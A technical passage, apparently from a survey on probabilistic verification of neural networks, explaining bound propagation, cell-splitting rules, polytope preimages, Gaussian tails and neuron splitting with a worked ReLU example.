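Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each input and is loose for most distributions. For many uniform inputs with similar weights, the normal approximation gives less than 10⁻¹³ when Hoeffding's inequality gives 10⁻⁴. With few inputs, Hoeffding's inequality can be weaker than the worst-case test, which uses no probability. The worst-case test proves that L is never negative if m ≥ εΣ|aᵢ|, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 10⁻⁴ only if m ≥ 4.29ε√(Σaᵢ²). With 784 equal weights, Hoeffding's threshold is 6.5 times lower. With 18 or fewer, it is higher, so the worst-case test is both easier to pass and stronger.

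Weng and colleagues measured the largest noise radius at which an image provably keeps its classification with probability 99.99%. For a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN's worst-case radius was 0.0316 and the probabilistic one was 0.0556, a gain of 76%. The gain fell to 11% for a seven-layer network on CIFAR, a set of small color photographs. Both gains are far below the factor of 6.5, partly because the linear bounds loosen as the radius grows. This loosening also explains why lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% on the two-layer network raised the radius only to 0.0582. Just beyond that radius, the mean of L drops below zero and Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful bound.

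The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a confidence is a probability over the input noise. Unlike the confidence of a method that tests random samples, it does not weaken the guarantee, and for bounded noise the result is sound.

### Partial credit for undecided cells

Branch and bound can apply the same idea to each undecided cell. On the left half of the running example's square, where x₁ is at most 0.5, both preactivations range over [−1, 0.5]. Each upper line has slope 1/3, and the lower bound on f is

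$$f(x) \ge \tfrac16 - \tfrac23 x_1.$$

The bound's minimum over the cell is −1/6, so the plain test leaves the cell undecided. But the bound is at least zero wherever x₁ ≤ 1/4, which is half of the cell, so we can add 0.25 to the safe mass right away. Hoeffding's inequality would not give this result, because the bound's mean over the cell is 0.

A loop that gives a cell partial credit must store that credit with the cell. When it later splits the cell, it must replace the old credit with the credit for the two pieces, or it will count some inputs twice.

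On the box with x₁ in [0.5, 0.75] and x₂ in [0, 0.25], the linear bounds are exact, with f = 0.5 − x₁ + x₂. The function is negative below the diagonal of the box, a triangle with area 1/32, and nonnegative on the other 1/32. Partial credit therefore decides the whole box, which the plain test could never do, however finely the box was divided. Even with each side cut into 64 parts, at least 64 boxes along the diagonal would remain undecided, with a total probability of about 0.001.

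Two dimensions make the area easy to see. In d dimensions, one can rescale the box to the unit cube and flip inputs until all weights are positive. The share of the cube where a·x ≤ t is then

$$\frac{1}{d!\,\prod_i a_i}\sum_{v\in\{0,1\}^d}(-1)^{|v|}\max(0,\;t-a\cdot v)^d,$$

where |v| is the number of ones in the corner v. The term for v = 0 is the volume of a corner-shaped piece that may stick out of the cube, and the other terms correct for the parts outside. For the small box above, a = (1, 1) and t = 1, so only the first term is nonzero and the share is 1/2. The sum has one term per corner, which means 32 terms for five inputs and more than a million for 20. The terms also alternate in sign, so rounding errors grow.

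### Polytopes

A property with several conditions gives several linear bounds on the same cell, and splitting on neurons, which a later section covers, cuts cells along additional slanted planes. The result is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses polytopes to approximate the preimage of an output condition, which is the set of inputs that satisfy it. For each cell, the method computes a linear lower bound on each condition and keeps the part of the cell where all these bounds are at least zero. This part is a polytope, and every input in it satisfies the property. The polytopes from different cells do not overlap, so their volumes add up to a guaranteed lower bound on the safe volume. One minus the share of the input space they cover is an upper bound on the violation rate.

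α-CROWN searches for slopes of the ReLU relaxations that improve the worst value of the bound over the cell, while Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska search for slopes that make the polytope large. These goals can conflict. On the whole unit square, slope 0 gives a constant upper bound with a better worst case than slope 1, but this bound does not settle whether the property holds at any point. The slope-1 bound settles it on a quarter of the square, more than any other choice of slopes can.

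To maximize the polytope's volume, the method estimates it by drawing random points in the cell and counting how many fall inside the polytope. This count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the method replaces the yes/no test at each point with a smooth S-shaped curve and the minimum over the conditions with a smooth approximation. It then adjusts the slopes with gradient steps. Errors in the volume estimate cannot make the result unsound, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid polytope.

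The final volume, however, must be exact to give a guarantee. Exact methods typically list the corners of the polytope or cut it into simplices (the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles), and the number of either can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. No known exact method is fast for all polytopes. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska estimate the volume by sampling after each refinement and compute it exactly only when the estimate passes the required threshold. If the exact volume falls short, the refinement continues, so a wrong estimate wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

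On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, an exact preimage method took 6,363 seconds and produced 131 polytopes. The approximate method covered about 91% of the preimage with 12 polytopes in 11 seconds. For a lunar-lander controller, widening the range of one input from 0.5 to 2 raised the number of polytopes needed to cover about 75% of the preimage from 38 to 159, roughly in proportion. These coverage figures are estimated by sampling, because the exact volume of the preimage is unknown.

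*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear upper bounds to extend the method to polytopes that enclose the preimage. Together, the inner and outer polytopes bound the violation rate from below and above. New rules for choosing which input to split roughly halve the computing time needed for the same precision.

For Gaussian inputs, one has to integrate the density over each polytope instead of computing its volume, and the formula for boxes does not apply to polytopes with slanted sides.

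The allowed inputs can also form a polytope, for example when some combinations of values cannot occur. Boetius and colleagues enclose this polytope in a box and compute the conditional probability that an input violates the property given that it lies in the polytope. This equals the probability that an input lies in the polytope and violates the property, divided by the probability that it lies in the polytope. Their loop can bound both probabilities. In the running example, with inputs restricted to x₁ ≥ x₂, they are 1/4 and 1/2, so half of the allowed inputs violate the property.

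### Tails outside the partition

Gaussian inputs are unbounded, but linear bound propagation usually needs a bounded cell. Boetius and colleagues begin with an unbounded cell and cut it at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on. With standard Gaussian inputs, the piece above 4 has probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the piece above 8 has probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The outermost piece usually stays undecided, but its probability soon becomes negligible.

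Li and colleagues instead begin with a bounded box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. The box need not be very large. It has to extend about 4.75 standard deviations from the mean for five independent inputs and about 5.7 for 784.

The effect of truncation depends on how the program accounts for the missing tail. Let K be the starting box, τ the probability that the input lies outside K, and p_K the probability of a violation given that the input lies in K.

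| Accounting | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian probabilities, upper bound 1 − S | valid | valid, but never below τ |
| Gaussian probabilities, upper bound V plus the undecided cells in K | valid | can be too low by up to τ |
| Probabilities rescaled to total 1 on K | can be too high by up to τp_K | can be too low by up to τ(1 − p_K) |

The last row follows from p = (1 − τ)p_K + τq, where q is the unknown violation probability in the tail and can be anything from 0 to 1.

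Li and colleagues use the accounting in the top row, so their intervals are valid. Their basic stopping rule adds up the probabilities of only the undecided cells inside K, so the final interval can be wider than the target by τ. With τ = 10⁻⁵ this hardly matters for a network that fails on 5% of its inputs, but it matters a lot when failures are rare. If p_K is 10⁻⁶, the true p could be as high as 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is eleven times p_K, and no amount of refinement inside K can prove that p is at most 10⁻⁶.

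Small cells inside the box can add more to the undecided mass than the tail does. To save time, Li and colleagues stop refining cells whose probability is below a cutoff, which was 10⁻³ for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. They still count these cells in the undecided mass, as they must, and that mass ended between 0.08 and 0.65. Since each cell contributes at most 10⁻³, a total of 0.65 requires at least 650 cells.

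### Rounding

Rounding errors are small for a single cell but can build up. Programs on graphics processors often use 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below 1. Adding a cell's probability to a total in that range can therefore cause an error of up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, so a million additions could be off by up to 0.03. A cell with a probability below 3 × 10⁻⁸ would not change the total. With 64-bit numbers, the worst-case error for a million additions is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

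A separate problem is that subtracting two CDF values close to 1 loses precision. The probability that a standard Gaussian lies between 9 and 10 is about 10⁻¹⁹, but in 64-bit arithmetic both CDF values round to 1 and their difference is 0. Using the mirror-image interval from −10 to −9 avoids this, because 64-bit arithmetic represents numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1.

The interval V ≤ p ≤ 1 − S gets wider but remains valid if S and V are too small. A program therefore needs only a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of each settled cell. It should round down when computing S and V, and round up when computing 1 − S.

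### Inputs with a partly known distribution

The same reasoning applies when the input distribution itself is uncertain. Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of a Gaussian whose mean and variance are known only within limits. A probability box, or p-box, represents such an input by two CDFs, F̲ and F̅, and includes every distribution whose CDF lies between them. The probability of an interval then has limits of its own:

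$$\max\bigl(0,\;\underline F(b) - \overline F(a)\bigr) \;\le\; P(a < x \le b) \;\le\; \overline F(b) - \underline F(a).$$

Suppose x₁ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25 and a mean somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55. The probability that x₁ lies between 0.75 and 1 is between 0.101 and 0.176, depending on the mean. The p-box gives wider limits of 0.079 and 0.198, because it also includes distributions that are not Gaussian.

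Adding up these lower limits cell by cell works badly because, in this example, the lower limit is 0 for every interval no wider than 0.1, the width of the uncertainty about the mean. A fine partition could therefore settle every cell and still give S = V = 0. One has to merge neighboring settled cells before computing their probability. Even then, refinement cannot remove all the uncertainty. For example, if the network violated the property exactly where x₁ > 0.75, the p-box would allow any p from 0.115 to 0.212.

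Another approach fixes the probabilities and leaves their locations uncertain. An interval Dempster–Shafer structure is a list of intervals, which may overlap, each with a share of the probability. For example, if we divide the p-box above into four equal shares, the third share has probability 0.25 and lies somewhere in the interval [0.45, 0.72]. A verifier then propagates the intervals through the network with interval arithmetic. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) generalizes these structures by allowing each share to be an interval too.

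This approach loses information when it stores each neuron's distribution separately. In the running example with uniform inputs, each input can be represented by two intervals, [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], with probability 1/2 each. The output of either ReLU unit is then 0 with probability 1/4, in [0, 0.5] with probability 1/2, and in [0, 1] with probability 1/4. If nothing is known about how the two outputs depend on each other, f could always or never be negative, so the bound on p is [0, 1]. Applying interval arithmetic directly to the four quarters of the square uses the same input intervals but gives a bound of [0, 0.5], because it keeps track of which inputs occur together. Goubault and Putot reduce this loss by attaching the probabilities to zonotopes, slanted shapes that preserve linear relations between neurons.

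Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, replace the sets with sample points. They choose points that cover the input p-boxes, pass them through the network, and prove error bounds for sufficiently dense coverings. They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, both as a standalone verifier and as a partial check on how much the set-based method overestimates the uncertainty.

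A covering can give guarantees because a ReLU network's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. In the running example, moving each input by at most 0.005 changes f by at most 0.01. Evaluating f on a grid with a spacing of 0.01 therefore gives its value everywhere to within 0.01. This takes about 10,000 points for two inputs, but would take 10 billion for five inputs, as in ACAS Xu.

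## Choosing which cell to split and where

The choice of which cell to split next and where to cut it affects only how fast the interval for p narrows, but the effect can be large. Within the time limit, Boetius and colleagues solved 8 of 18 small fairness problems with one rule for placing cuts and all 18 with another.

### Which cell to take first

A first-in-first-out loop takes open cells in the order it created them, so it finishes one generation before starting the next. Boetius and colleagues' SelectProb rule instead takes the most probable open cells. They adapted the idea from FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier.

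If the inputs are uniform on a box and every cut halves a cell, taking cells first-in-first-out is equivalent to taking the most probable cell first, because all cells of a generation have the same probability. Under a Gaussian distribution the two orders differ. Suppose a network has five independent standard Gaussian inputs, and the loop has cut each one at 0, at 1, and then at 0.5 or 2. The cell where every input lies between 0 and 0.5 has probability 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and the cell where every input exceeds 2 has probability 6 × 10⁻⁹. Both are fifteen cuts deep, so a first-in-first-out loop would bound them in the same generation, although settling the central cell narrows the interval on the violation probability about 42,000 times as much.

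The order in which cells are split matters less to a yes/no verifier when the property holds, because it has to settle every cell anyway. A probabilistic verifier usually stops early, so the order affects how much probability mass it leaves undecided.

SelectProb ignores how close a cell is to being settled. A large cell that straddles the boundary between safe and violating inputs is split before a slightly smaller one, even if the smaller one needs only one more cut. Boetius and colleagues use SelectProb in all their experiments and do not measure its gain over first-in-first-out selection.

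### Which input to cut

The simplest rule is to halve the cell's longest side. This takes almost no computation, but it ignores how the network depends on each input, as *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural network controllers, points out. The choice of side also depends on units, because measuring a distance in feet instead of miles makes that side 5,280 times longer.

BaBSB tries out every possible cut with a cheap bounding method. For each input i it halves the cell along i and computes interval bounds [ℓ, u] on f for both halves. The score of the cut is

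$$\text{score}(i) = \max\Bigl(\max(\ell_{i,1},\, \ell_{i,2}),\; -\min(u_{i,1},\, u_{i,2})\Bigr),$$

and the loop cuts the input with the highest score. The score is large if one half is nearly safe (a high lower bound) or nearly violating (a low upper bound). For a network with five inputs this takes ten runs of interval arithmetic per cell. CROWN then bounds only the two halves that the loop keeps.

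Take the left half of the square in the running example, where x₁ is at most 0.5, and add a third input x₃ between 0 and 10 that the network does not use.

| Cut | Interval bounds on the two halves | Score | What linear bounds settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ at 0.25 | [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | one half |
| x₂ at 0.5 | [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.5] | 0 | both halves |
| x₃ at 5 | [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.5 | nothing |

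The longest-edge rule cuts x₃ four times, making 16 copies of the cell, before x₂ becomes the longest side. BaBSB does not pick x₃, but it gives x₁ and x₂ the same score because its formula counts only the better half, even though cutting x₂ settles the whole cell. The original BaBSB, designed for yes/no verification, compares cuts by the worse of the two lower bounds and would choose x₂ here. Boetius and colleagues tried several variants and found the one that counts the better half most successful. One plausible reason is that settling one half already narrows the interval for p, whereas a yes/no verifier must settle both.

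Ties are common, so the implementation rounds all bounds to four decimals and picks at random among the best inputs. It uses a fixed random seed, which makes runs repeatable.

*Closing the Loop* describes a score that takes less computation because it reuses the coefficients of the linear bounds already computed for the cell. A simple version multiplies the size of each coefficient by the cell's width along that input. The lower bound on the cell above is 1/6 − 2x₁/3, so x₁ scores 1/3 and the other two inputs score 0. This rules out x₃, but it also rules out x₂, the best input to cut. Cutting x₂ helps because it makes one ReLU unit stable in each half, which changes the coefficients.

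Boetius and colleagues also define a mixed rule, BaBSB-LongestEdge-k, which splits the longest edge at depths k, 2k, 3k and so on, and uses BaBSB at all other depths.

### Unbounded, integer and categorical inputs

Cutting an unbounded input at 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on (in general, at max(2a, 1) for an input that ranges from a upward) always leaves one piece unbounded. The longest-edge rule would keep cutting this tail forever if the loop kept selecting it, because an infinitely long side is always the longest. But the loop selects cells by probability, and the tail soon becomes too improbable to reach the front of the queue.

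For a categorical input, the loop separates one category at a time, eventually leaving a cell where all the indicators are 0. No real input looks like this, so the cell has probability zero and the loop discards it. The loop can't split on an input whose lower and upper limits are equal, such as an integer range with only one value left.

The longest-edge rule works poorly for categorical inputs unless the inputs are rescaled. An employment indicator that runs from 0 to 1 has a side of length 1, while an age between 17 and 95 has a side of length 78. The rule would narrow age to one or two years before it first split on employment, even if employment determined the output.

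### Why the interval closes on p

Boetius and colleagues prove that the interval converges to p if f = 0 has probability zero and the loop meets three conditions. The bounds must converge to each other as a cell shrinks to a point, the splitting rule must eventually split along every input, and the selection rule must eventually select every cell with positive probability.

Interval arithmetic and CROWN meet the condition on bounds. In the running example, the lower and upper bounds on a cell with sides of at most w differ by at most 4w.

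SelectProb meets the condition on selection. Let C be an open cell with positive probability. Only finitely many open cells can be chosen before C, and the loop either settles each of them or cuts it. For bounded continuous inputs, each cut halves the cell's volume, whichever input is cut. Because the inputs have a density, the probability of the pieces tends to zero as their volume does. After finitely many rounds, every piece is therefore less probable than C, and SelectProb chooses C next. With uniform inputs on the unit square, at most 1,023 larger cells can be chosen before a cell of area 1/1,024.

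As long as an input x with f(x) = 0.1 lies in an undecided cell, the loop eventually selects and cuts that cell, and the cuts eventually shorten every side. Once every side is shorter than 0.025, the bounds are less than 0.1 apart. The upper bound is at least f(x) = 0.1, so the lower bound is positive and the cell is safe. The same argument works for any other nonzero value of f(x), except that the cell is violating if f(x) is negative. Apart from a set of probability zero, only inputs with f = 0 stay undecided forever. These also have probability zero, so the undecided mass tends to zero.

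The loop therefore eventually decides whether p is below any threshold other than p itself, which makes the verifier complete. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

In the January 2025 version of the paper, a splitting rule counts as cutting every input if, for each cell and each input, *some* descendant of the cell becomes narrower along that input. The argument above needs nearly all descendants to become narrower. The longest-edge rule meets this stronger requirement on bounded cells, since with d inputs any d consecutive cuts leave every side at most half as long as the longest side was before. The mixed rule meets it too, but much more slowly. With k = 10 and five inputs, guaranteeing the same reduction can take up to 50 levels of cuts, and a full tree of that depth has about 10¹⁵ cells.

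### Why BaBSB falls outside the proof

BaBSB can keep cutting one input and never touch the others. Let x₃ lie between 0 and 1 and subtract 0.1x₃ from the running example's output:

$$f = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - 0.1x_3.$$

In a slice of the unit cube where x₃ lies in [a, b] and the other two inputs are uncut, halving along x₁ or x₂ leaves the interval upper bound at 0.5 − 0.1a in both halves. The halves' lower bounds are all below −0.5, so x₁ and x₂ both score −0.5 + 0.1a. Halving along x₃ at the midpoint m lowers one upper bound to 0.5 − 0.1m, for a score of −0.5 + 0.1m. Since m is larger than a, x₃ always scores higher and is chosen.

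The loop therefore cuts the cube into ever thinner slices. Every slice contains both safe and violating inputs, so even perfect bounds could not settle any of them, and the interval for p stays at [0, 1] forever. In the actual implementation, rounding eventually ends this, because after about ten cuts the scores agree to four decimals and the random choice among ties can pick x₁ or x₂. By then there are roughly a thousand slices, and each needs its own cuts of x₁ and x₂. The mixed rule with k = 10 forces a cut of x₁ or x₂ after 512 slices, and the longest-edge rule splits both inputs within three cuts.

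Despite this, BaBSB performed best when Boetius and colleagues compared the rules on the 18 FairSquare problems, which combine three networks, two definitions of fairness and three input distributions. They allowed 15 minutes for each problem.

| Rule for cuts | Bounding method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | CROWN | 8 |
| BaBSB | CROWN | 18 |
| Mixed rule, k = 10 | CROWN | 18 |
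| BaBSB | Interval arithmetic | 14 |

The longest-edge rule was faster on four easy problems. The mixed rule took slightly longer than BaBSB, but the slowdown is small in exchange for a guarantee. These networks have two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons, and every input except sex is unbounded. This puts the longest-edge rule at a disadvantage because it must split infinite sides first, so the gap could be smaller on problems with bounded inputs of similar scale.

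### Cuts guided by samples

The rules so far all cut a bounded side at its midpoint, but Li and colleagues also choose where to cut. They take the most probable undecided cell, evaluate the network at random points in it, and fit a regression tree to the results. A regression tree repeatedly divides the points, each time by a threshold on one input, so that the output varies little within each group. Because each threshold applies to a single input, the tree's leaves are boxes.

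Li and colleagues draw half of the points from the input distribution and half uniformly, though they tune this ratio for each benchmark. If all outputs are safe or all are violating, they keep these points. Otherwise they draw again and discard most points far from the safety boundary. They sort the points by the distance of the output from the threshold and discard a point with probability

$$1 - \exp\bigl(-\mathrm{rank}(|f(x)|/\sigma)\bigr),$$

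written here for a single condition. As printed, the scale σ has no effect, because dividing every distance by the same number does not change their order. If the ranks run 0, 1, 2 and so on, fewer than two points of a batch survive on average. The algorithm repeats the draw until it has enough points or reaches a limit, then fills any shortfall with ordinary samples.

The tree chooses the threshold that minimizes

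$$\text{impurity} = \frac{n_1 \operatorname{Var}_1 + n_2 \operatorname{Var}_2}{L^{\alpha}},$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of points on the two sides, Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances of their outputs, and L measures how far the points spread along the input being cut. The denominator favors cuts across long sides. With the chosen value α = 0.05 the preference is weak: a side ten times longer lowers the impurity by only about 11%. Trees of depth 5 give up to 32 boxes per selected cell, and CROWN then bounds each box.

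The random points do not weaken the guarantee because they only determine where the cuts go. CROWN's bounds classify each box as safe or violating, and the error function gives the box's probability. If the samples miss a small violating corner, CROWN still cannot prove the box safe, so the box stays undecided. Biased sampling would, however, distort an estimate of p computed from the same points.

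However, a cut can make cells easier to certify without reducing the variance. The running example is symmetric about x₂ = 0.5, so cutting the square there gives two groups with the same distribution of outputs and leaves the variance unchanged. Yet this cut, combined with one at x₁ = 0.5, settles half of the square. Li and colleagues partly guard against missing such cuts with an option to use the longest-edge rule for the first cuts, until the probability of a cell falls to a set level.

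Regression trees left less undecided mass than a longest-edge loop on all nine collision-avoidance networks with tanh activations, for example 0.068 instead of 0.226 on one network. Both used the same bounding method and a limit of 1,800 seconds. The regression trees always finished in time, while the longest-edge loop ran out of time on seven networks. But the longest-edge rule solved only 8 of the 18 FairSquare problems, so beating it does not show that regression trees beat BaBSB.

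Li and colleagues sketch a termination proof that adapts the standard one for branch and bound. The standard proof relies on cuts that shrink every side of a cell. A regression tree may cut very close to an edge or, like BaBSB, neglect an input, and the sketch does not address either case.

### Cuts along slanted planes

Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut cells along arbitrary planes for yes/no verification. Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Cutting the square into boxes never proves that the output is at most 1, because on the box with side w at the corner (1, 1), the unit is unstable and the linear upper bound is 1 + w/2, however small w is. A single cut along x₁ = x₂ makes the unit stable on both sides, which proves the property.

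In general, Hjort and Rezine pick an unstable unit and compute linear lower and upper bounds on its preactivation. They divide the cell into a part where the lower bound is at least zero, so the unit is on, a part where the upper bound is at most zero, so the unit is off, and the part in between. For each part, they rotate the coordinates so that the cut runs parallel to an axis, and use a linear programming solver to find the part's limits in the new coordinates. They then run bound propagation in both the new and the old coordinates, taking into account the unit's known state.

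On the ACAS Xu networks, the method needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, a verifier that cuts one input at a time, in 93.5% of the instances. In one instance it proved the property with 64 subproblems instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of the instances, because solving the linear programs takes time. It also uses a different linear relaxation from ReluVal, so the slanted cuts may not account for the whole reduction in subproblems. The method is not guaranteed to terminate.

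The gain would be smaller for probabilities. A yes/no verifier must settle even the last tiny box at the corner (1, 1), but a probabilistic one can leave it undecided, which adds only w² to the undecided mass. The computation would also be harder. A yes/no proof can enclose each part in a rotated box, because a property that holds on the box also holds on the part. But the box's probability is too large to use for the part. For example, the triangle where x₂ ≥ x₁ has area 1/2, and the rotated box that encloses it has area 1. A sound lower bound on p requires the probability of the part itself, which is a polytope, and computing its exact volume can take exponential time.

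Independent standard Gaussian inputs are one exception, because rotating the coordinates does not change their distribution. Cuts along perpendicular planes therefore still produce boxes in rotated coordinates, and the error function gives their probabilities. Planes from different neurons are rarely perpendicular, so Wang and Tsiotras, who cut on neurons instead of inputs, estimate the probabilities by sampling.

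### Tighter bounds or more cells

Computing time can go into tighter bounds on each cell or into more cells. In the FairSquare results, CROWN was faster than interval arithmetic on every problem and solved four more. It is less clear whether moving from CROWN to α-CROWN is worth the extra computation. Each update of the slopes takes another backward pass, so twenty updates take at least as much computation as bounding the 14 pieces that three more rounds of cuts would produce. Boetius and colleagues allow α-CROWN in their verifier but use plain CROWN in their experiments, and do not measure the difference.

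Better bounds cannot settle a cell that contains both safe and violating inputs. Dividing the running example's unit square into 256 equal boxes shows how much room for improvement this limit leaves. As before, an upper bound of exactly 0 counts as proof of violation.

| Bounds | Undecided boxes | Undecided mass |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 24 | 0.094 |
| CROWN | 10 | 0.039 |
| Exact range of f | 8 | 0.031 |

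Of the boxes that interval arithmetic leaves undecided, 16 could be decided with tighter bounds, and CROWN decides 14 of them. Even a perfect bounding method could decide only two more. The other eight lie across the boundary, and their contribution can be reduced only by splitting them further or by counting the part of each box that is already settled.

This balance shifts for larger networks, where many unstable units make CROWN's bounds loose on cells far from the boundary. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that, for yes/no verification, relaxing several neurons jointly gives much tighter bounds and substantially reduces the number of splits. The improvement was greatest for larger and less regularized networks, where additional splits bring diminishing returns.

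## Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Linear bounds are loose because of unstable ReLU units, and splitting input boxes stabilizes those units only indirectly. A verifier can also split a cell on a unit directly, separating the inputs where the unit's preactivation y is at least zero from those where y is negative. The unit is stable on both parts, so neither needs a relaxation for it.

The preactivations in the running example are y₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Splitting on both produces the same four triangles as the exact calculation. Their violating areas are 3/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 0, which add up to 5/16.

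### Activation patterns

An activation pattern lists, for every ReLU unit, whether it is on (1) or off (0). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines the region of a pattern as the set of inputs that can produce it. Every layer is linear on such a region. If D⁽ᵏ⁾ is the diagonal matrix with the pattern of layer k on its diagonal, then

$$y^{(k+1)} = W^{(k+1)} D^{(k)} y^{(k)} + b^{(k+1)}.$$

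Substituting one layer into the next makes every preactivation, and f itself, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The sign condition on each unit is then one linear inequality, so the region is a polytope. The algorithm in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) verifies a network on a bounded domain by visiting every such polytope and checking the linear function on it.

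The number of regions depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of units. One layer of 50 units has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, conceivable patterns. With two inputs, the units' boundaries are 50 lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 1,276 pieces. With five inputs the limit is about 2.4 million, and with 50 or more inputs all 10¹⁵ patterns can occur. A verifier for networks with many inputs therefore has to stop splitting long before it has fixed every unit.

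### Bounding one branch

BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras, fixes the signs of some units and uses linear bounds for the rest. Each branch is a set of constraints of the form yⱼ ≥ 0 or yⱼ < 0. Linear bound propagation under these constraints treats the fixed units as linear and gives bounds L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) that hold on the branch.

The branch itself may have a complicated shape. In the first layer a preactivation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the constraint yⱼ ≥ 0 has a flat boundary. In deeper layers yⱼ depends on other units that may still be unstable, and the boundary can have many bends. BaB-prob replaces yⱼ there with linear lower and upper bounds, which come from the same propagation. Written for violations, the probability that an input lies in the branch and violates the property is between

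$$\underline{p}_B = \mathbb{P}\bigl[U(x)<0,\; \underline{y}_j(x) \ge 0 \text{ for units fixed on},\; \overline{y}_j(x) < 0 \text{ for units fixed off}\bigr]$$

and

$$\overline{p}_B = \mathbb{P}\bigl[L(x)<0,\; \overline{y}_j(x) \ge 0 \text{ for units fixed on},\; \underline{y}_j(x) < 0 \text{ for units fixed off}\bigr].$$

Every condition is a linear inequality in x, so the lower and upper bounds are both probabilities of polytopes. The lower bound is the probability of the inputs that provably lie in the branch and provably violate the property. The upper bound is the probability of the inputs for which the linear bounds rule out neither membership in the branch nor a violation. Wang and Tsiotras state the formulas for the safe probability, which swaps the roles of L and U.

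The proof goes layer by layer, because the bounds on a second-layer preactivation hold only for inputs that satisfy the branch's first-layer constraints. An input counted in the lower probability satisfies the first-layer constraints, since those are exact. The second-layer bounds are therefore valid at that input, and they imply that it satisfies the second-layer constraints too. Repeating this argument up to the last layer shows that the input lies in the branch and that f is negative there. Conversely, all the bounds are valid at any input in the branch, so if f is negative at that input, the upper probability counts it.

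BaB-prob adds up the lower and upper probability bounds over all branches to get an interval for p. If the interval is still too wide to decide the question, it splits the branch with the largest gap between its bounds on an unstable unit, then bounds both parts. This rule skips a high-probability branch whose bounds are nearly equal, whereas SelectProb chooses cells by total probability alone.

In the running example, a split on y₁ gives two branches.

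| Branch | Linear bounds on f | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ ≥ 0 | 1 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ f ≤ 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 1/8 | 5/12 |
| y₁ < 0 | (x₂ − x₁)/2 ≤ f ≤ 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 |

The interval for p shrinks from [0, 1] to [0.125, 0.667]. The first branch has the larger gap between its bounds, so it is split next. Splitting it on y₂ makes f linear on both parts, with violating probabilities of exactly 3/16 and 1/16, which narrows the interval to [0.25, 0.5]. Splitting the other branch on y₂ gives 1/16 and 0, so after three splits both ends of the interval equal 0.3125.

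### Choosing the neuron

The order of splits matters more in deeper networks. Suppose the example has a third unit that receives f, and the new output is g = ReLU(f) − 0.25. Before any split, the bounds on f are −x₁ and 0.5, and the violation probability of g is between 0 and 1. If the first split is on the sign of f, the linear bounds cannot prove whether f is negative on any set of inputs with positive probability, so both branches have a lower probability of 0. Almost every input might belong to either branch and might violate the property there, so both upper probabilities are 1. Their sum is 2, which is worse than the upper bound of 1 before the split.

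Wang and Tsiotras measure this problem with the uncertainty level of an unstable unit,

$$q(y_j) = \mathbb{P}\bigl[\underline{y}_j(x) < 0 \le \overline{y}_j(x)\bigr],$$

the probability of an input for which the linear bounds leave the sign of yⱼ open. For the third unit above, this level is 1 at the start. Once both first-layer units have fixed signs it is 0, because f is then exactly linear in every branch.

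The uncertainty level is only a rough guide to the gap after a split. Wang and Tsiotras prove that, after a split on yⱼ, the gap in each new branch is at least the probability of the inputs that leave the sign of yⱼ open and also meet the branch's other conditions. The uncertainty level ignores those other conditions so, as they acknowledge, it is an upper bound on this lower bound. In the branch y₁ ≥ 0, for example, the third unit has a level of 0.375, but the inputs counted in that level have a probability of only 0.292 within the branch. A level of zero doesn't guarantee a small gap. In the two-unit example, both first-layer units have level zero, yet a split on one of them leaves an interval 0.54 wide.

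The first of two splitting rules, BaB-prob-ordered, starts at the first ReLU layer and moves to the next layer only when no unstable units remain in the current one. Every unit it picks has an uncertainty level of zero, since nothing before that unit needs a relaxation. The rule does not specify which unit to pick within a layer.

The other rule, BaBSR-prob, ranks the unstable units by BaBSR, a score from yes/no verification that estimates how much a split would raise the lower bound on the output. It splits on the highest-scoring unit whose uncertainty level is at most a threshold, 0.01 in the experiments. Such a unit always exists, because the one the ordered rule would choose has level zero.

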